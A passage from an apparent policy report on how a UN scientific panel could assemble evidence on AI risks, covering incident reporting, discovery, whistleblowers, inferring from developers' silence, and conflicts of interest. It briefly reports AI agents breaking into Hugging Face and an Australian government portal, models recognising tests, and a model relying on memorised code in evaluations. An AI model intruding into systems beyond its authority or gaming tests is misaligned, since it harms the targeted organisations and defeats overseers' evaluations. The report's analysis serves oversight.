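The state must begin publishing summaries of incidents in January 2027, which would be early enough for the UN panel's report in May. The first summary will be anonymous and combine all the incidents, so the panel could learn roughly how many there were but not which company or model was involved. If no one has died and no catastrophe has happened, the number may be close to zero, and the panel would learn very little from it about how often developers lose control of their agents.

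Voluntary reporting has so far produced more. In September, OpenAI published a framework promising to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* noted that OpenAI disclosed the same month that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. An international body can read such disclosures the day they appear, though companies may be selective about what they disclose.

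### Subpoenas and court discovery

American regulators can demand documents that no international body could get by asking. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for material on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

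The FTC must generally keep the information it collects this way confidential. It may share some of that information with foreign law enforcement agencies, but a scientific panel with no enforcement power would not qualify. The panel would have to wait for the FTC to publish a complaint or a settlement. Myrow noted that such investigations can take years, and many end without either.

Court discovery is more promising. Before a trial, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers can question witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened at OpenAI. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, reports that a public interest law group had already sued over the same attack in September, so California is not the only possible source of this evidence.

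Discovery gives documents only to the other side, and judges often order the parties to keep sensitive material confidential. That material usually becomes public only when someone files it with the court or uses it at trial. A settlement could keep it private permanently, or it could require its release, as Minnesota's settlement with the tobacco companies did for their files. California could insist on similar terms, though OpenAI would have stronger security reasons than a cigarette maker for keeping some documents secret.

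A case of this size usually takes years to reach trial, so the UN panel cannot count on having OpenAI's internal emails for its 2027 report. The panel also has no obvious way to get them sooner. US federal courts can order people to give evidence for use in a foreign or international tribunal, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that this power covers only governmental and intergovernmental bodies that decide disputes, and the UN panel does not decide disputes.

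Legal action can still preserve evidence for a later inquiry. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the states still knew so little that their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, cited news articles for its account of the attack. A company risks penalties in court if it destroys records after such a demand, though routinely deleting logs before one may be legal.

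Companies can use discovery too. During its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, one of the groups, said the company wanted to know about every former employee the group had spoken to and what they had discussed (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*). An employee who confides in a campaign group therefore cannot be sure that the group can keep the conversation secret.

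The UN could keep such secrets better. Under a 1946 convention that the United States has joined, documents held by the UN are immune from seizure and court orders. This immunity would not cover copies on an employee's laptop or in a campaign group's files.

### Incident databases

Researchers who count AI incidents mostly rely on public databases. The OECD's monitor automatically collects news articles from around the world and uses AI to sort them into incidents and hazards. MIT's tracker classifies cases from the AI Incident Database. Volunteers submit reports to that database, mostly from the press, and editors review them. Both the monitor and the tracker are free, so an international body can use them immediately.

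Incident databases depend on the press, which limits what they can show. The false tip to the Philadelphia police happened in July, but a database built on news reports could not have included it before October. Most of the 80 cases in California's complaint may never appear separately, because nobody has described them in public. The counts also rise when journalists become more interested in AI or companies become more open, even if the number of failures stays the same. If the OECD and MIT both list an incident, they may be relying on the same news article.

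The databases are most useful for finding cases to investigate and comparing types of visible harm. They cannot show whether one developer's agents escape control more often than another's, because a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will have more recorded incidents than one that never searches.

### What protects a whistleblower

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and from using contracts to silence them. Companies risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and employees can sue over retaliation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the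 report.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and sees a dangerous test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Protection also depends on whom an employee tells. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to CalMatters. A safety researcher who sent the same information to the UN panel or the British government would not have that protection. Federal trade-secret law similarly gives immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation, but it does not mention foreign or international bodies.

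The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, including contractors and job applicants, and has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Whistleblowers can report to national authorities or EU institutions, and can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. A confidential message to the UN panel fits neither route, because the UN is not one of those authorities and a private message is not a public disclosure. The directive would also do little for someone who works in San Francisco under an American contract.

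The UN can promise a witness confidentiality, as Michael Kirby's commission did for North Korean refugees, but it cannot stop a company from firing an employee or an American court from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against one. For now, the safest way for an AI company employee in California to get information to an international panel is to report it to the state's attorney general, whose office can investigate and put what it finds in a public complaint that the panel can cite.

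## How should a record treat silence, selective disclosure and disagreement?

When an international panel asks a developer for test results, the developer may ignore the request or answer only part of it, and the panel's members may disagree about even a full answer. Economists have worked out what buyers should conclude from a seller's silence, and courts have rules for parties that refuse to hand over evidence. A scientific panel can learn from both, but it should be slower than a court to treat a refusal as proof.

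### Why silence can imply bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie, and buyers know that he has counted the apples. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would gain by saying "at least three". For the same reason, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

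Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) similarly concludes that an audience should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever the other side withholds is very unfavourable. This requires that disclosure cost nothing and that the audience be able to detect when someone is withholding information. If both conditions held for AI, a developer's silence about a biological test would mean the result was alarming.

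The second condition often fails, because outsiders may not know whether the developer ran the test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business. One reason, explained in *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025), is that investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from a manager with no news. Investors give silent firms some benefit of the doubt, which managers with bad news exploit.

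Jiang's equation can be applied to the apples. Suppose every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, and there is a probability p that the seller never counted. A seller who has counted will stay silent if he has fewer than t apples, where

p × (50 − t) = (1 − p) × t² / 200

If buyers are sure that he counted, p and t are both zero, which is Grossman's result. If there is a one-in-ten chance that he did not count, he can hide any number up to about 24, and if the chance is one in two, any number up to about 41.

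### A worked example for AI

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious hazard, and everyone knows that its developer has run a test that never errs. A developer that finds a hazard publishes the result 30% of the time, and one that finds none publishes 80% of the time. So the developer stays silent in 70% of cases with a hazard and 20% of cases without one. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence,

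chance of a hazard, given silence = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.30 ≈ 47%

Silence has more than doubled the chance of a hazard, though it is still slightly more likely that there is none.

Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the developer tested the model. A developer that did not test has nothing to publish, so the chance of silence rises in both cases:

- with a hazard: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85
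- without a hazard: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

chance of a hazard, given silence = (0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.60) = 0.17 / 0.65 ≈ 26%

Outsiders can now infer very little from the same silence. This assumes that developers are as likely to test dangerous models as safe ones. If they avoid testing models they are worried about, silence should cause more concern.

Commercial secrecy also weakens the inference from silence. If developers with reassuring results published only half of them, for fear of helping competitors, silence would raise the chance of a hazard to just 26% even if every developer had tested. A firm may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses. A high hacking score, for example, might please investors and alarm regulators.

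### Why a duty to test matters

A law that only requires developers to publish what they know could leave the public knowing less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that firms investigate risks less when they must reveal what they find, because they can no longer keep quiet about bad results. The problem would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but regulators know too little to do that.

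A duty to test prevents a developer from escaping the rule by not testing. In the invented example, it would also raise the estimate drawn from a developer's silence from 26% back to 47%, even if publication stayed voluntary. But such a duty can be too narrow. Polinsky and Shavell noted that American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and that mattress makers had to test for fire but not for toxic smoke. An AI law that named particular tests could similarly miss dangers that regulators had not thought of, or require a test that every new model passes.

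An international panel cannot impose a duty to test, but it can first ask each developer whether it ran a certain kind of test, and then ask for the result. A yes or no gives away few secrets. A developer that answers yes can no longer benefit from doubt about whether a result exists. The panel can also use past practice to infer whether a test was run. If a company published biological test results for five models in a row and omits them for the sixth, it probably ran the test again.

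### When a developer publishes only part of the evidence

Grossman's reasoning about "at least six apples" also applies to vague safety statements. If a developer says only that a model stayed below its danger threshold, readers should allow for the possibility that it came close. The developer may have a security reason for leaving out the exact score, so the omission is a reason to ask for the score, not a finding that the model came close.

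A developer that repeats a test can choose which results to publish. Suppose a dangerous model passes a test half the time. If the developer runs the test three times, the model has a seven in eight chance of passing at least once, and the developer could truthfully publish that pass alone. A panel should therefore ask how many times the developer ran the test as well as how the model scored.

Developers can also choose whether to test with safeguards on or off. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing both results. It proposes that companies give dangerous details confidentially to government AI institutes, which would write public summaries. A panel could then cite those summaries.

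In December 2025, none of 12 developers had promised in its safety framework to let outside evaluators report their findings without suppression, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). On the transparency of test results more generally, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI 64% and Google DeepMind 43%. These scores measure companies' promises, which may differ from their practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made new commitments on outside evaluation.

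Readers are unlikely to notice the gaps by themselves. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least until they had repeated feedback. Governments do not get such feedback about catastrophes, so a panel should list the missing results next to the published ones.

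### Standards of proof and confidence scales

A panel also has to decide how strong evidence must be before it states a finding. International bodies have developed several standards for different kinds of claim.

| Standard | What it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A person's guilt in a criminal trial | Evidence that leaves no reasonable doubt |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Whether an event or pattern of conduct took place | A reliable body of information, consistent with other material |
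| IPCC confidence | How well founded a scientific finding is | A judgement of the evidence and of how far experts agree |
| IPCC likelihood | How probable an outcome is | A probability from data, models or expert judgement |
| Berkeley Protocol | Material that investigators find online | Careful collection, preservation and verification |

The UN inquiry into North Korea used a "reasonable grounds" standard of proof, which would suit a claim such as "staff knew about the message board before the attack". The standard has no percentage attached, so readers should not take it to mean "very likely". The inquiry generally wanted a second source to support each witness. When there is no second source, OHCHR advises investigators to check whether the details of the witness's account fit known facts and similar incidents. This check would help if an engineer were the only witness to an alarming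 test.

The IPCC's scales suit general claims, such as "AI models lower the expertise needed to make a biological weapon". In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told authors to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. Authors use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. The IPCC uses separate terms for probability, including "very likely" (at least 90%), "likely" (at least 66%), "unlikely" (at most 33%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%).

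The IPCC tells authors not to write "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, when they do not know, and this rule is especially useful for AI. If a panel has little evidence on biological misuse and its members disagree, it should write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues also wanted authors to rate each step of a conditional claim separately. For example, a panel might be confident that an AI system outside human control could do great damage, but much less confident that one will get out of control.

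The scales are not easy to use. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied them inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. Printing the percentage next to each likelihood term would reduce the confusion.

The United Nations' *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* covers how to gather, analyse and preserve online material, but not how much of it an investigator needs. A blog post, *Berkeley Protocol* (2025), lists its six phases as online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. If someone posts what looks like a leaked message from an AI company, an investigator should save a copy and record where and when it appeared before trying to verify it, because the post may soon be deleted.

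### When a refusal counts as evidence

Courts and arbitrators sometimes draw an adverse inference, concluding that evidence a party refuses to produce would have hurt its case. arbitration.ru's *The institute for making an adverse inference* gives three conditions: the party controlled the evidence, the evidence was relevant, and the party had no convincing reason to refuse. In *Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan* (2013), a company said its witnesses would be in danger if they testified against Uzbekistan. None of them lived there, so the tribunal rejected the excuse and drew the inference.

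A party's refusal to provide evidence cannot normally make up for the other side's failure to support its own case. In *WNC Factoring v. Czech Republic*, the company alleged corruption and asked the tribunal to count an employee's failure to testify against the Czech government. The tribunal declined because the company had not produced enough initial evidence of corruption, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Inferences in Defense of Good Faith*. *Some Normative Inferences about Inferences in International Arbitration* points out that an adverse inference is strongest when the refusal has no other reasonable explanation. *La deducción de inferencias negativas de la no producción de prueba* (2017) reports that judges and arbitrators can draw such inferences but rarely do.

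The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, has been inconsistent about drawing inferences against a side that does not produce evidence. Scharf and Day (2012), in *The International Court of Justice's Treatment of Circumstantial Evidence and Adverse Inferences*, compared two cases in which one side had sole access to important evidence. The court was willing to draw such inferences in *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters. It declined to do so in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, although the circumstances seemed similar to Scharf and Day.

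A scientific panel has good reasons to be stricter than a court about inferring anything from silence. A court must rule for one side even when evidence is missing, whereas a panel can report that it does not know. Many tribunals can also order a party to produce a document, but a developer can refuse a request from the UN panel without breaking any rule, and it can usually give a plausible commercial or security reason. To convert silence into a probability, a panel would also need to know how often developers test and how often they publish, and nobody has measured these rates.

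The opposing argument is that silence does carry information, as the worked example shows, and that a panel which ignores it lets companies withhold bad results without consequence. A panel can meet much of this objection by publishing what it asked and when, whether the developer said a result exists, and what reason the developer gave for withholding it. A government can then draw its own conclusion. Because of the evidence dilemma, it may reasonably require a test before release without any finding that the model is dangerous.

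### How to label a claim

Each important claim could carry a short label stating where it came from, whether anyone independent supports it, whether anyone has repeated the test, and how the developer replied. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym, an academic test of reproducing known software flaws, could be labeled this way.

| Entry | Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym |
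|---|---|
| Source | Anthropic, which developed the model |
| Independence | Academics designed the test. The UK AI Security Institute had access to the model and found a significant improvement, but on other tests |
| Replication | Possible only for organisations with access to the model |
| Developer's reply | To be requested: how many attempts the model had at each task, and whether it could have seen the flaws in training |

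With this label, the panel should write "Anthropic reported a score of 83.1%" and make no stronger claim about the exact figure. It could be more confident that Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models, because the British institute's tests support that broader claim. The question about training matters because testers found that GLM-5.3 had relied on remembered code in a similar kind of test.

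The independence entry should count original sources, not publications. For instance, the three accounts of how many agents attacked Hugging Face would probably count as one source. The label should also note whether a claim helps or hurts the developer. An admission of failure is usually more believable than praise, but a high hacking score is both a warning about the model and good publicity for it.

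*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement for developers' replies that a panel could borrow. The developer gets a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for the removal of sensitive details, while the evaluators keep control of the text. Without a deadline, a company could delay a finding by not answering. If the company misses the deadline, the label should read "no reply", so that readers know it had a chance to correct the claim.

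### How to print dissent

Agreement within a panel can be misleading. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down an estimate before discussion begins. They also wanted authors to decide early which topics need a collective finding and which need a range of views. A panel that leaves this until the final draft will be tempted to choose wording vague enough for everyone to accept, and critics have already complained that the UN panel smoothed over disagreement.

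When a panel's members disagree about a risk, the panel should print each estimate, how many members hold it, and what they disagree about, rather than an average. If 30 members put the chance of some catastrophe at 1% and ten put it at 20%, the average is about 6%, which none of them believes. Members may disagree because they interpret the same experiment differently, or because they expect different progress over the next five years, which no experiment can settle yet.

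A record can print dissent without giving each side the same space. Dissenters should name the finding they reject, cite their evidence and state what result would change their minds, and the majority should answer. An objection without evidence needs only a sentence. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming. The finding that models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested is close to meeting that standard, because outside researchers have confirmed it. Forecasts about loss of control are not close to meeting it.

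Some minority views deserve attention because of what would happen if they were right. Mastrandrea and colleagues asked for information on unlikely outcomes with very large or irreversible effects, since governments need it to manage risk. A sceptical government might object that this favours the most worried experts. The panel can reduce that danger by reporting the probability of a disaster separately from its harm, since greater harm may justify more precaution but does not make the disaster more likely. It can also hold members who see almost no risk to the same rules.

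Panel members who can publish a dissent have less reason to leave. When three members of WHO's group on the origins of COVID-19 had their names removed from its report, readers learned that they objected but not necessarily which findings they disputed. A signed dissent would have had to specify those findings. A dissent should also state the member's interests. If an employee of Google DeepMind rejects a finding about a Google model, the objection may come from loyalty to the company or from knowing the model better than anyone else on the panel. Readers can judge the objection only if they know who employs the member and can see the evidence for it.

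## What makes such a record legitimate?

A government may ignore an assessment even when its science is sound. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, concluded that scientific work is more likely to influence decisions when its users see it as relevant, credible and legitimate at the same time. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. A companion paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, discusses cases such as El Niño forecasts in southern Africa and fisheries in the North Atlantic. These are environmental and farming cases, so how well the pattern holds for AI is a matter of judgement.

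Information is relevant if it helps people with a decision they face. It is credible if it meets accepted scientific standards, and legitimate if the people who produced it were fair and considered the interests of those it affects. *From regional climate models to usable information* adds that information needs enough of all three qualities. A flawless and fair study of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would not help a minister decide what to do about the models of late 2026.

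Improving one quality can weaken another. Long reviews make the IPCC's reports more credible, but a review of AI that took as long would describe obsolete models. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN panel's thematic briefs can come out faster than its annual reports but get less scientific scrutiny. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

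People also disagree about which quality matters most. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Britain said trust in the panel's independence and rigour was essential to its legitimacy. Iran said the voice of developing countries "must be heard", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

### What each kind of absence costs

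A developer that withholds data or denies access mainly makes the record less credible, because the panel must either trust the developer's own account or leave a gap. It also makes the record less relevant, because governments want to know about the next models, and a panel that cannot examine unreleased models can only describe those already released.

When a government refuses to endorse a report, the report loses legitimacy with that government and perhaps with its allies, but the science in it doesn't change. The same is largely true when a government stays out of the body that produces it, unless the government's experts stay away too.

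A record made without the 118 countries outside the major discussions on AI governance is less legitimate. It is also less relevant to those countries, since nobody has asked what they need to know. A company's absence can make a record more legitimate, because people who distrust the industry may trust a panel more without the company, even though the panel knows less.

*Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* describes joint fact-finding, in which the people affected help to produce the evidence, as one recommended way to balance the three qualities. This works only if those people take part, so a panel has to justify going ahead without developers or governments when they do not.

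### Whether a record without the developers is uninformed

The case against going ahead without the leading developers is that they know things about frontier models that nobody else does, that a panel can learn these things only if they take part, and that a record without them is too poorly informed to rely on.

Developers know more about training, internal models and everyday use, but less about what happens outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, knew about the July break-in before OpenAI did. A hospital or a power company may also know more than a developer about what would happen if an AI system failed there.

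A panel only partly needs the developers to take part. Members who work for developers can share general knowledge, and outsiders can test released models, though not internal ones. The UN panel is also limited to reviewing existing research. The International Chamber of Commerce (2025), which lobbies for business, had asked for this limit in its comments on a draft of the panel's founding resolution. Nothing shows that its lobbying led to the limit, but having asked for it, the group has weak grounds to complain that the panel relies on what others publish.

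The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a record with gaps is too uninformed to use. If every developer boycotted the panel, the finding that models can recognise tests would still stand, but a finding on how much the newest models would help someone make a biological weapon would not.

The argument also seems to give developers a veto, because any company could discredit a record by staying away. Its defenders can reply that the evidence is still missing, no matter whose fault it is. Learning that a developer was uncooperative doesn't help a health minister who needs to know whether its model could help make a pathogen. That is a good reason for a panel to express less confidence in the findings that depend on the missing evidence, but not to withhold the others.

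### Whether people with a stake should judge

A second argument for keeping developers at a distance is that they have a stake in what a panel finds. People with a stake judge less fairly even when they are honest, so developers should not judge.

Developers clearly have an interest in the outcome, because a finding that a model is dangerous could drive away customers or bring new rules. There is good evidence from medicine that such interests affect judgement, since drug trials paid for by manufacturers reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials. But this argument only rules out developers judging the evidence, and they could still supply it.

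A harder problem is that almost everyone who understands frontier AI has some stake in it. Oweke notes that industry funds much AI research. Governments want their own companies to succeed or their rivals' companies to face limits. People who study catastrophic risk may raise money more easily when the risk looks large. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, is also co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. If the UN excluded everyone with an interest, it would have few experts left.

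Interests differ in size and directness. Someone who works for Google DeepMind could lose money or a job over a finding about a Google model. A professor who has long warned about AI may be just as biased but usually has less to lose. Similarly, the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy does not treat a strongly held view as a conflict if the person does not stand to gain from it. This distinction supports letting company employees advise on models from their employer or its competitors but not decide the findings. WHO's cancer agency applies the same limit to its invited specialists. Bengio should also declare LawZero's funding, because it may depend on how dangerous donors think AI is.

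By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. They could not impose a finding on the other 36, but it is less clear whether they could block one, because the report does not define the "broad consensus" behind it.

The UN has put company leaders in a body separate from the panel. The AI for Good Global Commission, which Jack Clark of Anthropic joined, also includes the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and the president of Microsoft, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. Its agenda includes infrastructure, health, education and safety, but it does not assess scientific evidence. The separation is sensible but easy to miss, because the commission planned its first meeting in Geneva for 8 July, the day after the end of the forum in the same city where the panel presented its report.

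### Whether people at risk need the makers' consent

A third argument is that people have a right to examine the risks they are exposed to. AI exposes people all over the world to risks they did not choose, so an international panel can examine those risks on their behalf, whether or not the developers agree.

Some of this exposure is already clear, as when OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal. Exposure to catastrophe is more contested, because nobody knows how large the risk is. But people do not have to prove a danger before they may investigate it, since otherwise no investigation could start.

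The claim that they are entitled to examine the risk could mean that nobody may stop them from studying what they can reach, as South Korea and Japan could study the banned gas that drifted over from China. It could also mean that the maker has to help them, which is a much stronger claim. Someone who lives next to a chemical plant can reasonably expect an inspector to go in, but not the company to give every neighbour its designs.

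It is also debatable whether the UN panel acts for the people at risk. The governments of 117 countries voted for its members, and some of those governments do not answer to their citizens. Still, a campaign group or a university would have a weaker claim to speak for the people at risk.

American officials object that countries should govern AI for themselves. On that view, American developers answer to American institutions, which already test their models, and a Kenyan's exposure to risk gives the UN no authority over a company in California. But a Kenyan cannot vote in American elections or read the confidential test results that developers give the US government, and the panel does not claim authority over anyone. This reply justifies examining a company's models without its consent, but not forcing the company to open its files, which would take a law in a country that has power over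 it.

### The fight over government influence

The governments that negotiated the panel's founding resolution mostly agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but they disagreed about its independence from governments. Developing countries wanted a bigger part in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to guide how the panel was run. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel, according to Oweke, who had spoken for one side.

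Developing countries worried that a panel outside their influence would overlook their needs, a concern about relevance and legitimacy. Richer countries worried that political influence would damage the panel's credibility. Each side's position also served its own interests. Most leading AI researchers work in richer countries or China, so a contest on expertise alone would favour those countries, while developing countries have a majority of votes in the General Assembly.

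The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested one compromise, an advisory council that could amend the panel's text and approve its reports by a two-thirds majority, with notes of dissent. No single member could have blocked a finding, whereas a single government can at the IPCC. The UN made the panel more independent still by giving governments no say over the text.

That independence had a drawback. In the IPCC and IPBES, a similar body on biodiversity, all member governments jointly decide the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the AI panel, so they adopted what Oweke calls a "vague resolution". The panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must now write and apply the rules. Apart from the UN's general rules for experts, they therefore decide how to police conflicts that may include their own.

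Governments had also tried to limit the influence of UN staff. Oweke reports that they did not want the UN's office for digital technologies to run the secretariat and looked to a group of UN agencies instead. However, the office does coordinate the secretariat.

### The July 2026 critique

A week after the panel published its first report, Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the report had not shown that the panel was independent.

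The critics first complained that the panel had named its four donors without saying how much each gave, whether the help came as money or in kind, or what conditions were attached. They also complained that it had published no declarations of its members' interests. Both complaints are accurate, and the panel could answer them in a few pages. A July 2025 draft of the founding resolution, which the United Nations (2025) posted online, called for voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of names without amounts falls short of that. By contrast, Tech Policy Press, the website that ran the critique, disclosed below it that the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors, also funds the site. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

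Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel had smoothed over disagreement that its mandate is to record. They have a strong case on this point. Forty experts from many disciplines surely disagree about the danger of losing control of AI, but the report does not show how many of them do or why.

The critics found it inconsistent that the panel warned about developers testing their own models and then relied on evidence from developers and people close to them. One of their examples, the estimate of how fast AI agents are improving at long tasks, is weak because the best-known work behind it is by METR, which is not a developer. The panel's discussion of hacking is a better example. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a hostile blog post, calls the panel's sources on Claude Mythos Preview an "entirely closed circle" because they came from Anthropic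 and Mozilla, which had early access to the model. That goes too far, since Mozilla was describing repairs to its own browser, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests would have been a more independent source.

The last major complaint was that the panel gave priority to frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining why, and that this matched the research interests of some prominent members. The report is broader than that suggests, with chapters on the economy, human rights and child safety, and most of the evidence gaps it lists have nothing to do with catastrophe. However, the panel wrote only that it had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, without saying how it chose them. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that such a choice is always partly political. Evidence can show how likely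 a harm is, but not whether a small chance of catastrophe matters more than a harm that is happening now. That makes it more important for the panel to publish its reasons.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's wording hides the companies that make the decisions. A 2019 OECD definition described AI as working towards "human-defined objectives", while the panel's definition mentions neither humans nor objectives, only systems that "perceive, learn and act". The panel did write elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm from persuasive AI content. But a record that many governments will quote should name the company wherever it describes a company's decision.

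### What the panel and the UN have answered

The UN already had some safeguards for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, which neither directs the science nor approves the findings. The panel added in its report that each member had promised, as a UN expert, not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

These statements answer the critics' question about whether governments could filter the panel's reports as they filter the IPCC's summaries, but not their other questions. A promise not to take instructions would not address the financial interest of a member who owns shares in an AI company. Private disclosure lets the UN spot conflicts of interest, but outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on them.

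The panel does not appear to have published a detailed reply to Tucker and colleagues. Ahmed reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September, after the Byline Times investigation of the panel's links to donors. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a finding, but does not show that anyone changed it. Readers can only check if they know which members and findings the conflict might affect.

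### Rules on conflicts of interest elsewhere

Even unfounded suspicion can damage a report. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a network of the world's science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine the work of a fully competent panel. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that other international bodies have dealt with this problem in different ways.

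| Body | What the public can see | What happens when there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each expert's declaration, in a searchable database | The agency restricts the expert's role, and bars current employees of drug companies from its assessments |
| World Health Organization | Relevant interests, disclosed ahead of meetings and reports | WHO can limit an expert's part in the work or exclude the expert |
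| IPCC | No individual declarations | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |
| UN panel on AI | Members' employers, but no declarations | Its first report sets out no procedure |

The IPCC's system protects the privacy of its authors, some of whom face harassment. But it also requires the public to trust a committee, which is easier when the body has decades of work behind it than when it is new. Tucker and colleagues therefore recommend published, itemised declarations like those of the European Medicines Agency. The agency does this for thousands of experts, so doing it for 40 should be manageable.

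The agency's ban on industry employees would suit the panel less well than WHO's option of limiting an expert's part in the work. Drug regulators can find university doctors who have run trials of similar medicines, but the panel has few comparable experts outside industry.

Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee from outside the panel to decide when a member should step aside, so that the co-chairs do not rule on their own cases. The critics propose replacing donations tied to particular work with a common fund, so that nobody can link one government's contribution to one finding.

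## Does such a record influence those who stayed out?

A government or company can reject a shared record and still change its behaviour because of it. The 1997 landmine treaty affected several governments that never joined, although five European members decided in 2025 to leave. The 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons has public support and has helped persuade some investors to avoid weapons makers, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The AI reports are much newer, and their clearest effect so far is on a law in California.

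### Routes of influence

| Route | How it could reach a party that stayed out | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Other governments raise the findings until the absent party has to answer them | It takes up a subject it had ignored and responds to specific findings |
| Grounds for law | Participating states pass laws that bind foreign companies selling there | Lawmakers cite the record for a rule they had not already planned |
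| Stigma | The conduct becomes embarrassing | The absent party gives up the conduct, or hides it, when continuing would be useful |
| Investors and buyers | Funds sell their shares, or customers demand safeguards | They name the record or treaty as a reason, and the company changes course |
| Courts and domestic critics | Judges, legislators and journalists use the findings at home | A judge relies on a finding, or critics win a concession with it |

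A change that comes soon after a report may have another cause. If the change was under way before publication, the dates can rule out the report as the cause. Otherwise, the best evidence of the report's influence is a document or witness showing that the decision-makers used its findings.

### Landmines

By the early 1990s, Red Cross surgeons were treating many civilians who had stepped on mines, often years after the fighting had ended. The ICRC published the surgeons' findings, and in 1996 it added a study of 26 conflicts, which concluded that antipersonnel mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. The landmine record therefore included evidence on whether the weapon was useful, unlike the record of the later nuclear conferences.

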